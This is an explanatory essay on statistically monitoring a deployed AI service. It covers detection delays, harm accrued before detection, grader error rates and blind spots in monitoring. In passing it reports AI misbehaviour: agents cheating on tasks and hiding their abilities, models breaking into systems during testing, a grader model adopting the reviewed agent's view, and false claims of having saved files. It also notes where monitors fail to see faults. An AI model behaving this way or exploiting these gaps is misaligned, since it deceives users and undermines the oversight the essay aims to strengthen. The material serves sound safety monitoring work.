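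The size of the rise matters far more than the tolerance for false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats to the evidence required, or about three hours. The same formula with other rises, from the same baseline and with the same run length, gives:

| Flags per 10,000 rise from 1 to | Information per conversation (nats) | Delay in the example service |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.00000048 | 86 days |
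| 1.3 | 0.0000041 | 10 days |
| 2 | 0.0000386 | 1.1 days |
| 5 | 0.00040 | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 43 minutes |

For small rises in the rate, the information is about excess² / (2 × baseline rate), so halving the excess roughly quadruples the delay, as with a fixed sample. Continuous testing lets an operator detect large faults early, but small ones still take a long time to find.

The estimate of a day is conservative, because the guarantee behind b = ln γ is very loose when single observations carry so little information. A threshold of 20.72 would actually produce one false alarm in tens of trillions of conversations. For one in a billion, a threshold of about 10.1 is enough, and the average delay drops to about 240,000 conversations, or just under half a day. This exact threshold usually has no simple formula, and Halme and Koivunen recommend finding it by simulation.

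"Optimal" here also refers only to the worst-case delay. In Halme and Koivunen's own simulation, with four detectors set to the same mean run length, CUSUM had the smallest worst-case delay, which occurred when the change came at the start. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure detected later changes faster. It adds up the evidence for every possible starting time, whereas CUSUM keeps only the strongest.

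A mean run length is also only an average. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a detector can have a long mean run length and still concentrate its false alarms in the early days, when a new model is under most scrutiny. Detectors that sum evidence in the Shiryaev–Roberts way have a stronger guarantee. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that with a threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/A. With A at a billion, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days of the example service is at most 1.5%.

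An e-detector adapts the e-value to faults that begin after monitoring starts. In effect, a gambler opens a new bet with every observation, and the operator watches the total. *E-detectors* (2022) shows that operators can average several e-detectors to cover faults of unknown size. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as apparently the first procedures with a proven mean run length (the average time before a false alarm) for many problems in which nobody can write down the exact distribution of the data.

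### Watching many categories at once

Operators want to watch for many kinds of misbehaviour, and each additional detector is another source of false alarms. Suppose the example service runs 20 CUSUMs, one for each category, and still wants only one false alarm per billion conversations overall. Each category may then cause one per 20 billion. The logarithm of 20 billion is 23.72, against 20.72 for a billion, so the delay grows by about 15%, or less than four hours. With a thousand categories it would grow by a third. (If the operator has tuned its thresholds by simulation, the extra hours are the same but make up a larger share of a shorter delay.)

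Pooling the categories to save those hours would be a bad mistake. If each of the 20 has a baseline of 1 flag per 10,000 and the rate doubles in one, the pooled rate rises only from 20 to 21 per 10,000, and a CUSUM aimed at that 5% rise would take about 17 days to detect it. Li saw the same problem in practice. When quality fell in only one topic, in a way the cheap grader could not detect, a single pooled test never caught it, even with the expensive grader scoring 30% of items. Separate tests for each topic and quality measure did catch it at the same sampling rates.

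The evidence required stays low only if the fault shows up clearly in one category, or in a combination the operator has listed. If the fault may shift any mixture of categories by any amounts, the detector has to estimate all the amounts at once. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound for this case, which adds half the number of categories times ln(ln γ) to the evidence required. For 20 categories and a run length of a billion, that term is about 30 nats, more than the original 20.7.

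### Where the guarantees fail

All of these tests assume a constant baseline, but *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that prompts, users and models change after deployment. If a change in users' habits raises the harmless baseline from 50 flags a day to 60, the CUSUM with the finely tuned threshold of 10.1 will give a false alarm about every seven weeks, instead of the expected five and a half years. With the cautious threshold of 20.72, the interval is still around 30 years, so the extra half day of delay seems worthwhile.

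Evidence from medicine suggests that a wrong baseline can cause more false alarms than repeated testing. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) took 93 health problems that nobody believes a flu vaccine causes, such as a bruised toe, and tested for them month by month against rates from the year before. Without any correction, 28.0% of those they could test produced a false alarm. Correcting only for repeated testing, with MaxSPRT, reduced this to 18.3%, still well above the intended 5%. When they also used these health problems to estimate the baseline's error and adjusted the threshold to match, the rate fell to 5.4%. An AI operator could estimate the error in its own baseline in a similar way, by tracking kinds of flags that an update cannot plausibly have affected.

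The operator can also allow for a range of baselines. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) shows that the delay limit then depends on the baseline in the range that is hardest to distinguish from the changed traffic. If the operator counts anything up to 60 flags a day as normal, a rise to 100 yields 11.1 nats of information a day instead of 19.3, and the delay grows from one day to nearly two.

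The baseline can also move because the grader has changed. Graders are often AI models from an outside supplier, who may update them without notice. To detect this, Li has the current grader regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Changes in the product cannot affect those scores, so any shift in them must come from the grader. This method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs with a real version change.

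The test can also fail when cases depend on one another. A CUSUM set for a doubling adds 0.69 for every flag, as if each were separate evidence. If one prompt spreads among users and produces 33 flags within an hour, the score will pass the alarm threshold of 20.72 even though the model has not changed. The operator may well want to know about such a burst, since the harm is real, but the burst is not proof of a faulty update. Counting distinct prompts or users instead of conversations removes much of the problem. E-value tests tolerate some dependence because they require only that the bets be fair given everything seen so far, but a burst breaks that condition too.

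Finally, the operator may have set the CUSUM for the wrong size of fault. If it is set for a rise from 50 flags a day to 100, the score tends to climb only when the true rate is above 72 a day. If flags rise to 65 a day, the score keeps falling back to zero, and with the threshold at 20.72 the signal takes about eleven months on average. A CUSUM set for that smaller rise would take ten days. The operator can run four CUSUMs side by side, set for rises of different sizes. The added delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of CUSUMs, as it does with the number of categories, so each takes only about 7% longer to signal.

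## How much harm accrues before detection, and which rates do the most?

The faults that take longest to find often harm people most slowly, so a long delay need not mean a lot of harm. The harm done before detection is the detection latency multiplied by the rate at which harm accumulates. It depends mainly on whether the misbehaviour already has a baseline rate. The figures for the example service are calculated from standard formulas, not taken from published measurements.

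### When one confirmed case is enough

Suppose that no earlier model ever made a false claim about a saved file, that a person promptly checks every flag, and that one confirmed case is enough to raise the alarm. The grader catches any given case with a probability of 4% (5% × 80%). The number of cases up to and including the first catch then follows the geometric distribution, like the number of rolls of a die until the first six. Its average is

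**expected cases up to the first catch = 1 / (graded fraction × sensitivity)**

or 25 in the example. Neither the misbehaviour rate nor the exposure appears in the formula, because they cancel. A fault that is 50 times rarer takes 50 times as long to find, but it also produces cases 50 times more slowly.

| Misbehaviour rate | Average time to first catch | Average cases by then | Cases after a further two days |
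|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 36 minutes | 25 | 2,025 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 12 hours | 25 | 125 |
| 1 in 10 million | 25 days | 25 | 27 |

The number of cases missed before the first catch depends heavily on chance. Half the time the grader catches one of the first 17 cases, but one time in twenty it misses about 75 or more in a row. If an operator waits for three confirmed cases before acting, an average of 75 will have occurred by then, or 250 if it waits for ten.

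On average, the grader must read 250,000 conversations to catch one false claim about a saved file, whatever fraction of traffic it grades. Grading 10% of traffic instead of 5% halves the time this takes, and so halves the number of cases that occur before detection from 25 to 12.5. But the operator pays for the extra grading every day, even when nothing is wrong.

Epidemiologists use the same distribution for the number of infections before a laboratory first sequences a new variant. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, applied it to the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus in Britain. They assumed that health services detected 25% of infections and sequenced 4.2% of those, or about one infection in 95. In their simulations, the variant had infected an average of 159 people by the first sequenced sample. The 95th percentile was 476, again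 about three times the average. The average exceeds 95 because the virus kept spreading in the week or so between a person's infection and sampling.

The cancellation depends on the example fault occurring at a steady rate. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* gives a formula in which the prevalence of a spreading disease at first detection is proportional to its growth rate, so faster growth means more harm.

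Response lag also makes the harm depend on the misbehaviour rate, as the last column of the table shows. During a two-day response, a fault in one of every 10,000 conversations harms 80 times as many people as it did before detection. If the response to the file-saving fault takes longer than half a day, the fault does more harm during the response than it did before it was first caught. For a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a faster response would prevent almost no harm.

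### When the fault adds to a baseline

When there is a baseline rate of flags, small faults do more harm before detection than large ones. Suppose the baseline is one flag in 10,000 graded conversations, the fault is present from launch, and the operator accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm. The average number of graded conversations before the signal is then roughly ln(1,000), or 6.9, divided by the information per observation. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) that no test with the same false-alarm risk can signal sooner on average when the observations are independent and follow the same distribution.

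If the grader flags every true case, the results for three sizes of excess are:

| Excess over the baseline | Graded conversations needed | Time in the example service | Excess cases before the signal | Excess cases in a two-day response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,200 | 12 minutes | 84 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 179,000 | 8.6 hours | 360 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14.3 million | 29 days | 2,900 | 200 |

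Halving a small excess roughly quadruples the wait but only halves the number of extra cases a day, so the total doubles:

**excess cases before the signal ≈ 2 × baseline rate × ln(1 / false-alarm probability) / (graded fraction × excess)**

The formula holds only when the excess is small compared with the baseline. For large excesses, the total number of cases before the signal levels off at a few dozen, much as it does without a baseline. For example, an excess of one in 100 produces about 38 cases.

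These figures are somewhat optimistic. They assume that the size of the excess is known in advance, and Agrawal and colleagues show that a test without that information needs still more data as the excess approaches zero. If the grader catches only 80% of true cases, the number of cases rises by a quarter when the baseline consists of true cases, because the grader misses some of those too. When the baseline consists of harmless conversations flagged by mistake, the lower sensitivity reduces only the flags from the new fault, and the number of cases rises by more than half for small excesses.

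For example, the painkiller rofecoxib modestly raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, which are already common among older people. More than 80 million people took it between 1999 and 2004. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it may have caused 1.3 million additional cardiovascular events. That number comes from applying the excess in one trial, 16 events per 1,000 patients, to everyone who took the drug. It may be too high, because in the British records used in the study, the risk rose clearly only after three months of continuous use. A drug that caused an otherwise unknown illness at the same rate would surely have raised suspicion much sooner. The study finds that the British records could have revealed rofecoxib's danger after two years with one study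 design and three with another.

### The worst rate

The inverse relation cannot hold for ever smaller excesses, because a model does not stay in service for ever. Suppose the developer replaces the model after 90 days. By then it has handled 900 million conversations, and the grader has read 45 million. If the excess is too small to detect in that time, the total harm is simply the excess multiplied by 900 million, so here a larger excess does more harm. Once the excess is large enough to detect before the replacement, a larger one does less. The worst excess lies where the two meet, at the point where the average wait for a signal equals the service life:

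**worst excess ≈ √(2 × baseline rate × ln(1 / false-alarm probability) / conversations graded over the service life)**

With the baseline and false-alarm risk above, this is about 5.5 per million, or one in 180,000. It adds 55 cases a day, or about 5,000 in 90 days. Over that period the grader would flag about 4,500 baseline cases and 250 extra ones. The extra flags are 3.7 times the normal scatter in such a count, just enough to pass the test.

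The figure of 5,000 is correct only if every such fault takes exactly the average time to produce a signal. In practice about 60% would produce one before the 90 days are up, some much earlier, and the average harm would be nearer 4,000 cases. The rate that does the most harm would hardly change.

The running example is very close to this worst rate. Without a baseline, the false claim about a saved file affects 25 people on average before the first catch. If it came on top of a baseline of one in 10,000, detection would take about 110 days on average. A model replaced after 90 days could then have affected 4,500 people without anyone noticing, 180 times as many as in the case with no baseline.

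In factory inspection, intermediate defect rates also let the most defects through. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes a plant that tests 52 items from each lot of 10,000 and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. If a lot is rejected, inspectors check every item and replace the defective ones. Few defects get through from very good lots, because they contain few, or from very bad lots, because they nearly always fail the test. The most get through when 6% of items are defective, which leaves an average of 3.7% defective after inspection. When 12% are defective, the average after inspection is only about 1.4%.

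The theory of choosing between uncertain options gives the same pattern. In the simplest version, someone tries two options for a while and then commits to the one that looks better. According to *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020), the loss over T rounds is at most T times the gap between the options when the gap is tiny, and falls roughly in inverse proportion to the gap when it is larger. The worst gap is therefore near 1/√T, and the worst loss grows with √T, just as the worst harm in the monitoring problem grows with the square root of the service life. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, cautions that worst-case limits of this kind are incomplete. An operator would also want to know how likely an excess of one in 180,000 is, which the formula doesn't give.

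Common faults can also do a lot of harm, because cases continue to accrue between the signal and the response. If the response takes two days, any excess above one in 4,000 causes more than 5,000 cases after the signal. Developers have a fair chance of finding faults of that size before release, provided the baseline is low or the tests are large. Testing helps much less against faults near the worst rate.

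### Weighting cases by severity

So far every case has counted the same, but to compare the harm from different faults, the operator has to multiply each fault's number of cases by their average severity. Without a baseline, each fault produces 25 cases before the first catch, so if we ignore response lag, the fault with the most severe cases does the most harm. A fault that loses each victim 100 hours of work but occurs only once in 10 million conversations does 2,500 hours of damage before the first catch, while the file-saving fault, at one hour a case, does 25. A team that ranked the two by daily harm would get 100 hours for the rarer fault and 50 for the file-saving fault, and would badly underestimate the difference.

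Severity is hard to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, on a four-step scale from none to severe, for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. It rated 0.076% of conversations as severe for potential distortion of beliefs, which could mean that the assistant confirmed a delusion. That would be 7,600 conversations a day in the example service. With a baseline that high, the worst excess would add nearly 14,000 cases over 90 days.

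More than 95% of the automated ratings in that study were within one step of a human's. That is good agreement for many purposes, but if an operator counts a severe case as ten moderate ones, confusing the two changes a case's weight tenfold. The ratings also measure potential harm more than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and they regard this as a lower bound because people who come to regret a decision may never return to say so.

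The operator can use severity to decide which conversations to grade. In the same study, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. If an operator graded a uniform sample for this kind of harm, about 40% of the graded conversations would be about software development, where it would find the least.

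Suppose a tenth of the example service's conversations concern health, and a case there does nine units of damage, compared with one elsewhere. If a new fault appears in each group and the grader reads the same fraction of both, 25 cases of each fault occur before that fault is first caught, doing 250 units of damage in total. If the grader instead splits the same amount of reading equally between the groups, it covers 25% of health conversations and 2.8% of the rest. Five health cases and 45 others then occur before their faults are first caught, and the total falls to 90 units. When faults are equally likely in every group, the best fraction to grade in each is proportional to √(damage per case / share of traffic).

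Uneven grading would distort estimates of the overall rate unless the operator corrects for it, in this example by counting each health flag as five true cases and any other flag as 45. Importance sampling similarly draws rare outcomes more often and gives each one less weight. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate the probability of harmful replies that would almost never appear in an ordinary test.

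### Clustered cases and unequal users

The average of 25 cases by the first catch holds up better than most results about detection when cases cluster. The grader picks conversations at random, so it has a 4% chance of catching each case whether the cases come evenly or in bursts. The timing changes the number of days until the first catch, but not the average number of cases. A burst can still do more harm if it ends before anyone has read the sample.

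Clustering does change the number of people affected. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, but only 0.03% of messages do. These figures describe users, not misbehaviour by the model, but they show how much a rate can depend on whether it counts users or messages. In an extreme case, the lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages in his conversations as self-harm content. These would be 377 cases in a count of messages but one in a count of people. According to the complaint, as described by Tech Policy Press, 181 of the messages scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.

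An operator can catch such a pattern earlier by sampling messages or conversations than by sampling users. A random 5% of messages would almost certainly include some of the 377, while a random 5% of users would miss this user 95% of the time. This also holds for milder clustering. If each affected user in the example has five bad conversations, sampling conversations catches the fault after 25 cases on average, compared with about 100 for sampling users and reading everything they write.

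Clustering is more damaging when there is a baseline, because it increases the random variation that hides the excess. Suppose baseline cases come in groups of 21, say from one user repeating a request. A 5% random sample breaks up most of the groups, but the number of cases in it still has twice the variance it would have without clustering. A small excess then takes twice as long to detect and does twice the harm in the meantime. The worst-case total harm rises by about 41%.

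Differences between users are a problem even without a baseline. If a fault occurs only in a language where the grader's sensitivity is 20%, 100 cases occur before the first is caught, instead of 25. The severity of a case can also depend on who encounters it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. A fault that occurs at random would affect such a person in only about one in twelve sets of 25 cases. If a user's distress triggers the fault, all 25 cases might involve someone in crisis, and an average severity taken from ordinary users would be far too low.

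Complaints may not help in those cases. Users' ratings were more often positive for conversations that Sharma and colleagues judged to have moderate or severe potential for distortion than for conversations overall.

### What an operator can change

An operator can choose most of these quantities, but not the rate of a fault it has not found. The table shows the effect of each change on its own, with 80% sensitivity in the first results column and 100% in the second.

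| Change | Average cases to first catch, no baseline | Cases at the worst excess over a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5,000 |
| Grade 10% of conversations instead of 5% | 12.5 | 3,500 |
| Cut the baseline rate to a tenth | 25 | 1,600 |
| Accept a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm | 25 | 4,100 |
| Replace the model after 30 days instead of 90 | 25 | 2,900 |

Lowering the baseline helps most in the second column, and it may take little work. At one flag in 10,000, the grader in the example produces 50 baseline flags a day, few enough for a person to read. If most of them are mistakes and a second reading removes 99% of them, the worst-case total falls from 5,000 to about 540. OpenAI notes that a useful level of sensitivity for rare events means tolerating some false positives, so it makes sense to follow a sensitive first grader with a stricter second reading. A second reading cannot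 remove true cases, so for those the operator has to define the category more narrowly or repair the old fault so that a new one stands out.

Relaxing the false-alarm limit has as little effect on harm as it has on delay. Accepting ten times the risk of a false alarm reduces the worst-case total harm by less than a fifth.

For common faults, shortening the response lag matters more than anything in the table. An excess of one in 1,000 causes 84 cases of harm before the signal, then 10,000 a day until someone corrects it. Serving fewer people at first would also slow that harm, although it would not change the 25 cases before a first catch. Shortening the lag does not reduce harm from the small excesses in the second column, which may never produce a signal.

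Replacing models more often limits how long a fault can last, but only if the next model doesn't share it. The operator also has to start collecting evidence again with each release. If three successive models each served for 30 days and each brought a new fault at its own worst rate, together they would cause nearly 9,000 cases, compared with 5,000 for one model that served all 90 days.

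## What do imperfect graders, small samples and late reports do to the delay?

The calculations so far assume that the operator knows its grader's error rates. In practice, the operator has to estimate them, often from a few cases. The grader's mistakes can also outnumber the true cases by more than a hundred to one. When they do, the false-flag rate can lengthen the wait for a signal from days to years.

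### Working back from flags to cases

The share of graded conversations that the grader flags mixes true cases with mistakes:

**flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate**

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published what became the standard correction, which solves the equation for the true rate:

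**true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)**

If a fault occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, twice as often as the false claims about saved files, and the grader catches 80% of cases but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, a million graded conversations will produce 8 true flags and 1,000 false ones. Ten million will produce 10,080 flags on average, and the correction converts that average to the true rate of one in 100,000. But the number of flags in a sample of this size typically differs from the average by about 100, which is more than the 80 true flags. About one such sample in five will have fewer than 10,000 flags, which makes the corrected rate negative.

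The correction also needs a very accurate false-flag rate. If the grader flags 1.01 harmless conversations per 1,000 and the operator assumes 1.00, the estimate comes out at one in 44,000, more than double the truth. To measure the false-flag rate with a standard error of 1%, the operator would have to confirm about 10,000 false flags by hand. An operator that only wants to know whether a new model is worse than the old one can compare their uncorrected flag rates, provided the grader makes mistakes equally often on both.

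### What a second review saves

The test used in the previous section had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm. When false flags far outnumber true ones, the amount of grading it needs is roughly

**graded conversations needed ≈ 2 × ln(1 / false-alarm probability) × false-flag rate / (true rate × sensitivity)²**

For the fault above, this gives 216 million graded conversations. The example service grades 500,000 a day, so it would need about 14 months, during which about 43,000 cases would occur.

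A second reviewer who rereads every flagged conversation can shorten this enormously. If the reviewer dismisses all but one in 1,000 of the false flags and confirms every true one, the false-flag rate falls to one in a million. The test then needs about 590,000 graded conversations, or a little over a day. (The formula above no longer holds at such a low false-flag rate, so this figure and most of those in the table come from the full information per observation.)

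| Second review | True flags per million | False flags per million | Graded conversations needed | Time in the example service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1,000 | 216 million | 14 months |
| Dismisses 90% of false flags | 8 | 100 | 22 million | 44 days |
| Dismisses 99% | 8 | 10 | 2.7 million | 5 days |
| Dismisses 99.9% | 8 | 1 | 590,000 | 1.2 days |
| Dismisses 99.9%, and a quarter of true flags | 6 | 1 | 910,000 | 1.8 days |

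The last row shows that a strict reviewer is worth having even if it rejects some true cases. The workload is also manageable, since the grader flags about 500 conversations a day, which take about 17 hours to read at two minutes each.

Getting to 99.9% may be hard, though, because the falsely flagged conversations are the harmless ones that look most like the fault. If 1% of them would fool any reviewer, adding reviews can't bring the false-flag rate below ten in a million.

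Sensitivity matters most when there is no second review, because it then enters the formula squared. Operators also tend to have imprecise estimates of it. If a grader flags 16 of 20 known cases, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. At 56%, the delay would be almost two and a half years instead of 14 months. With the review that dismisses 99.9% of false flags, the same error would lengthen the delay by about 70%, from 1.2 days to two.

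### How often AI graders are wrong

Measured error rates for AI graders are far above one in a million. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as graders on 1,505 pairs of responses, each containing a misbehaving and a harmless response to the same task. The misbehaving responses breached safety rules or permissions, were skewed by a misleading cue or sycophancy, or exploited loopholes in the task. The graders missed between less than 10% and about 70% of these responses, and those that missed fewer tended to flag more harmless ones (a correlation of −0.54). Stronger models might do better, since most of those tested were fairly cheap to run, as a grader for heavy traffic has to be.

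When Yang and colleagues required graders to quote evidence for each flag, the graders missed fewer safety breaches but flagged many more harmless responses. The requirement had little effect on how well they caught answers influenced by a cue, perhaps because no single passage in such an answer shows the influence.

Training a grader on known faults helped mainly with those faults. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate for that fault fell from 59% to zero, while it wrongly flagged 3% of harmless programs. But it missed 86% of the programs that exploited a loophole. After training on all 153,581 examples in their collection, the model missed 70% of loophole cases of a kind it had not seen, up from 49% before any training. An operator that keeps retraining its grader on the last fault may therefore take longer to notice a new kind.

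A grader with a 3% false-flag rate would be useless on its own for finding rare faults. Even with perfect sensitivity, it would take about 23 years in the example service to reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A benchmark with 1,505 harmless responses is also too small to show that a grader is good enough. By the rule of three, a grader that flagged none of them could still have a false-flag rate of one in 500, twice the rate that led to the 14-month wait.

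Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran a test by the evaluator METR, whose human reviewers had labelled logs of AI agents at work. When 5% of harmless logs were flagged, the best graders caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that such graders are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. However, the graders are useful for those estimates only when misbehaviour is common. If agents cheat on one task in ten, true flags outnumber false ones and the Rogan–Gladen correction works well. If they cheat on one in 100,000, a million logs give 8 to 10 true flags and 50,000 false ones.

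Two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to grade any of the logs. An operator that counts refusals as "no flag" will overestimate the fraction of conversations that were graded. The overestimate may be largest for the most disturbing conversations.

### Delay inside a conversation

Some graders read a conversation as it unfolds and can stop it before the harm is done. Their delay is measured in messages or words, as it is for the turn-by-turn tests and token-level alarms described earlier. But even with quick alarms in individual conversations, the operator still has to count them and compare the count with a baseline to find out whether the misbehaviour rate has risen across the service.

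Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured whether and when graders flag an AI agent that is being misused, in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They ran 17 grader set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, in which one AI model had written most of the text. In some transcripts a user asked for a harmful task in several steps, and in others the harmful instruction arrived in data from a tool. They counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the task.

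With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts, most set-ups caught 78% to 96% of the harmful multi-step tasks but placed their first flag at the right time in only 14% to 50% of them. Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The timing figures are somewhat too high, because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring. With thresholds set beforehand, one model's share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

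A grader's accuracy depends as much on what it looks for as on which model does the grading. For instructions that arrived through a tool, a set-up that judged the agent's actions flagged 95% of cases at the right time. Another set-up read the same transcripts but judged the intent of the requests, and it did no better than chance at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

When harm follows an early flag, the timing matters little to an operator that is only counting bad conversations, but often no harm follows. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts and changed each copy so that the agent refused at its first harmful step. On most models, graders that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals. A new model that refuses more often could therefore produce more flags than the old one, and the operator might withdraw it even though it is safer.

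A grader that stops conversations live reduces harm before anyone has noticed a trend, but only in the conversations it reads. In the example service, it would prevent two of the 50 false claims a day at the present 5% coverage, and 40 if it read every conversation. At a 10% false-flag rate, full coverage would also interrupt a million harmless conversations a day.

### Reading what the grader let through

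An operator who checks flags learns how many are false but nothing about the cases the grader missed, because nobody looks at those again. To measure them, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations more carefully.

A grader's sensitivity is especially important when several graders work in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal traffic. Probes first read the model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, before people respond. If each stage in a chain passes on only what it finds suspicious, later stages can't recover the cases that earlier ones dropped. Four stages that each pass on 90% of the true cases they receive would together catch about 66%. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks,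 and also audits current internal traffic. The audits are needed because recorded incidents can measure sensitivity only to faults that somebody has already found.

Suppose the example service runs a cheap first screen on all 10 million daily conversations, and it catches 40 of the 50 false claims about saved files. A careful grader then reads a random 5% of the conversations that the screen didn't flag. The screen misses ten cases a day, and the careful grader finds one of them every two days on average. After 30 days, the screen has caught 1,200 cases and the careful grader has found 15 more. Dividing 15 by 5% gives an estimate of 300 missed cases, so the screen's estimated sensitivity is 1,200 out of 1,500, or 80%. Because this estimate rests on only 15 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 88%.

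Only an AI grader can read half a million conversations a day. A team of people reading 1,000 unflagged conversations a day would find a missed case about once every 1,000 days.

The method also fails if the careful grader misses the same cases as the first one, because the screen then looks better than it is. METR saw signs of this risk when it investigated an incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators used AI models to do much of the reading of about 1,300 long transcripts. According to Hall and Thompson, METR found that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Having people reread a small part of the sample gives the operator at least a chance of noticing this problem.

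A grader's sensitivity measured on one model may not hold for the next. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the documentation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, argues that models have become harder to monitor and that OpenAI plays down the loss. It quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats the model's own alignment as the main protection against harm in wide public use, and values monitoring mainly for making misbehaviour more visible. If a new model misbehaves twice as often and the grader catches half as large a share of its cases, the number of true flags stays the same. In the example, the harm would rise from 50 cases a day to 100 while the grader still flagged two. An operator has to repeat the random reading with every new model to have a chance of seeing such a change.

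### What users report, and when

Users can notice faults that a grader cannot, but most users probably don't report them. The NIST workshops and the study of conversations with Claude gave reasons to expect this, and doctors have long had the same problem with unreported drug reactions.

The grader in the example catches 4% of all cases, and its first flag came after 12 hours and 25 cases. If more than 4% of affected users complained at once, complaints would on average reveal the false claims about saved files sooner than the grader does. If only 1% complain, the first complaint comes after an average of 100 cases, or two days. But someone who believes that a file is safe has no reason to complain until they look for it. If that takes five days, the first complaint arrives after a week, when 350 people have lost files.

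Late reports also make recent days look better than they were. Suppose only 30% of complaints about a given day's conversations arrive within three days. If six complaints about last Tuesday's conversations have arrived by Friday, the eventual total should be about 20. An operator that compares those six with the full count for a day last month will think the problem is fading. The estimate of 20 is rough, because with so few complaints the total could plausibly be anything from 7 to 44.

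An operator can also look for signs of trouble in conversations whose users never file a report. OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, and then judge whether the assistant did something wrong that might explain it. Conversations where the user's mood worsened are roughly twice as likely as others to contain a problem, so a grader that concentrates on them reads about half as much for each case it finds. This would do little to catch the file-saving fault, because the user leaves that conversation satisfied.

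### Traffic nobody may read, and faults in small groups

Privacy rules keep part of the traffic out of any sample. In the search for worsening moods, for instance, OpenAI uses only conversations whose users' settings let the company use their data to improve its models. If a quarter of the example service's conversations are excluded, the operator can still grade 500,000 a day from the remaining three quarters, and a fault spread evenly across all conversations takes no longer to find. Detection takes longer when the fault is concentrated in the excluded quarter, for example because it involves a tool that mainly business customers use. If 90% of cases occur there, about 190 will occur before the first catch instead of 25, and if all of them do, the grader will never find one.

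Public conversations are an imperfect substitute for private ones. When OpenAI ran its test with the WildChat collection, it expected that volunteers would share fewer sensitive chats and that AI use had changed a good deal since the chats were collected. Either difference could hide a fault or distort estimates of how often it occurs.

A fault that affects only a small group can also go undetected for a long time, even in traffic that the operator is free to read. If all 50 daily false claims about saved files occur in one language that accounts for 1% of conversations, speakers of that language meet the fault once in every 2,000 conversations, a hundred times the overall rate. If the grader also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, its daily flags rise from 50 to 52 across the whole service, and the operator takes nearly six months to detect the change. Within the language,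 flags rise from one every two days to five every two days, and a separate test detects the change in three and a half days. If the operator runs 100 such tests, one for each language, and makes each stricter to offset the larger number of tests, detection still takes less than six days.

This works for groups the operator can list in advance, such as languages, countries or versions of an app. It is much harder when the affected users share something the operator has no record of, such as a disability or an unusual way of phrasing requests.

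### When longer watching does not help

All the formulas for delay divide by the grader's sensitivity, so the delay is infinite when sensitivity is zero. This could easily happen in the running example. A grader that reads only the conversation sees the model tell the user that it has saved the file, but can't tell whether that is true. The operator could grade every conversation for a year this way and still find nothing. To catch 80% of false claims, the grader must also see a record of what the model's tools did, and adding that record would help immediately.

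Faults that appear only under rare conditions cause a similar problem. After 30 clean days, the example service can rule out an overall misbehaviour rate above one in 4 million. But suppose only one conversation in 100,000 in that time was a long task that the model worked on for hours. The grader would have examined the equivalent of only 120 such tasks, so by the rule of three the model could misbehave in up to one in 40 of them. If a new feature later makes long tasks 1% of all conversations, a fault that the 30 clean days seemed to rule out could affect up to 2,500 people a day.

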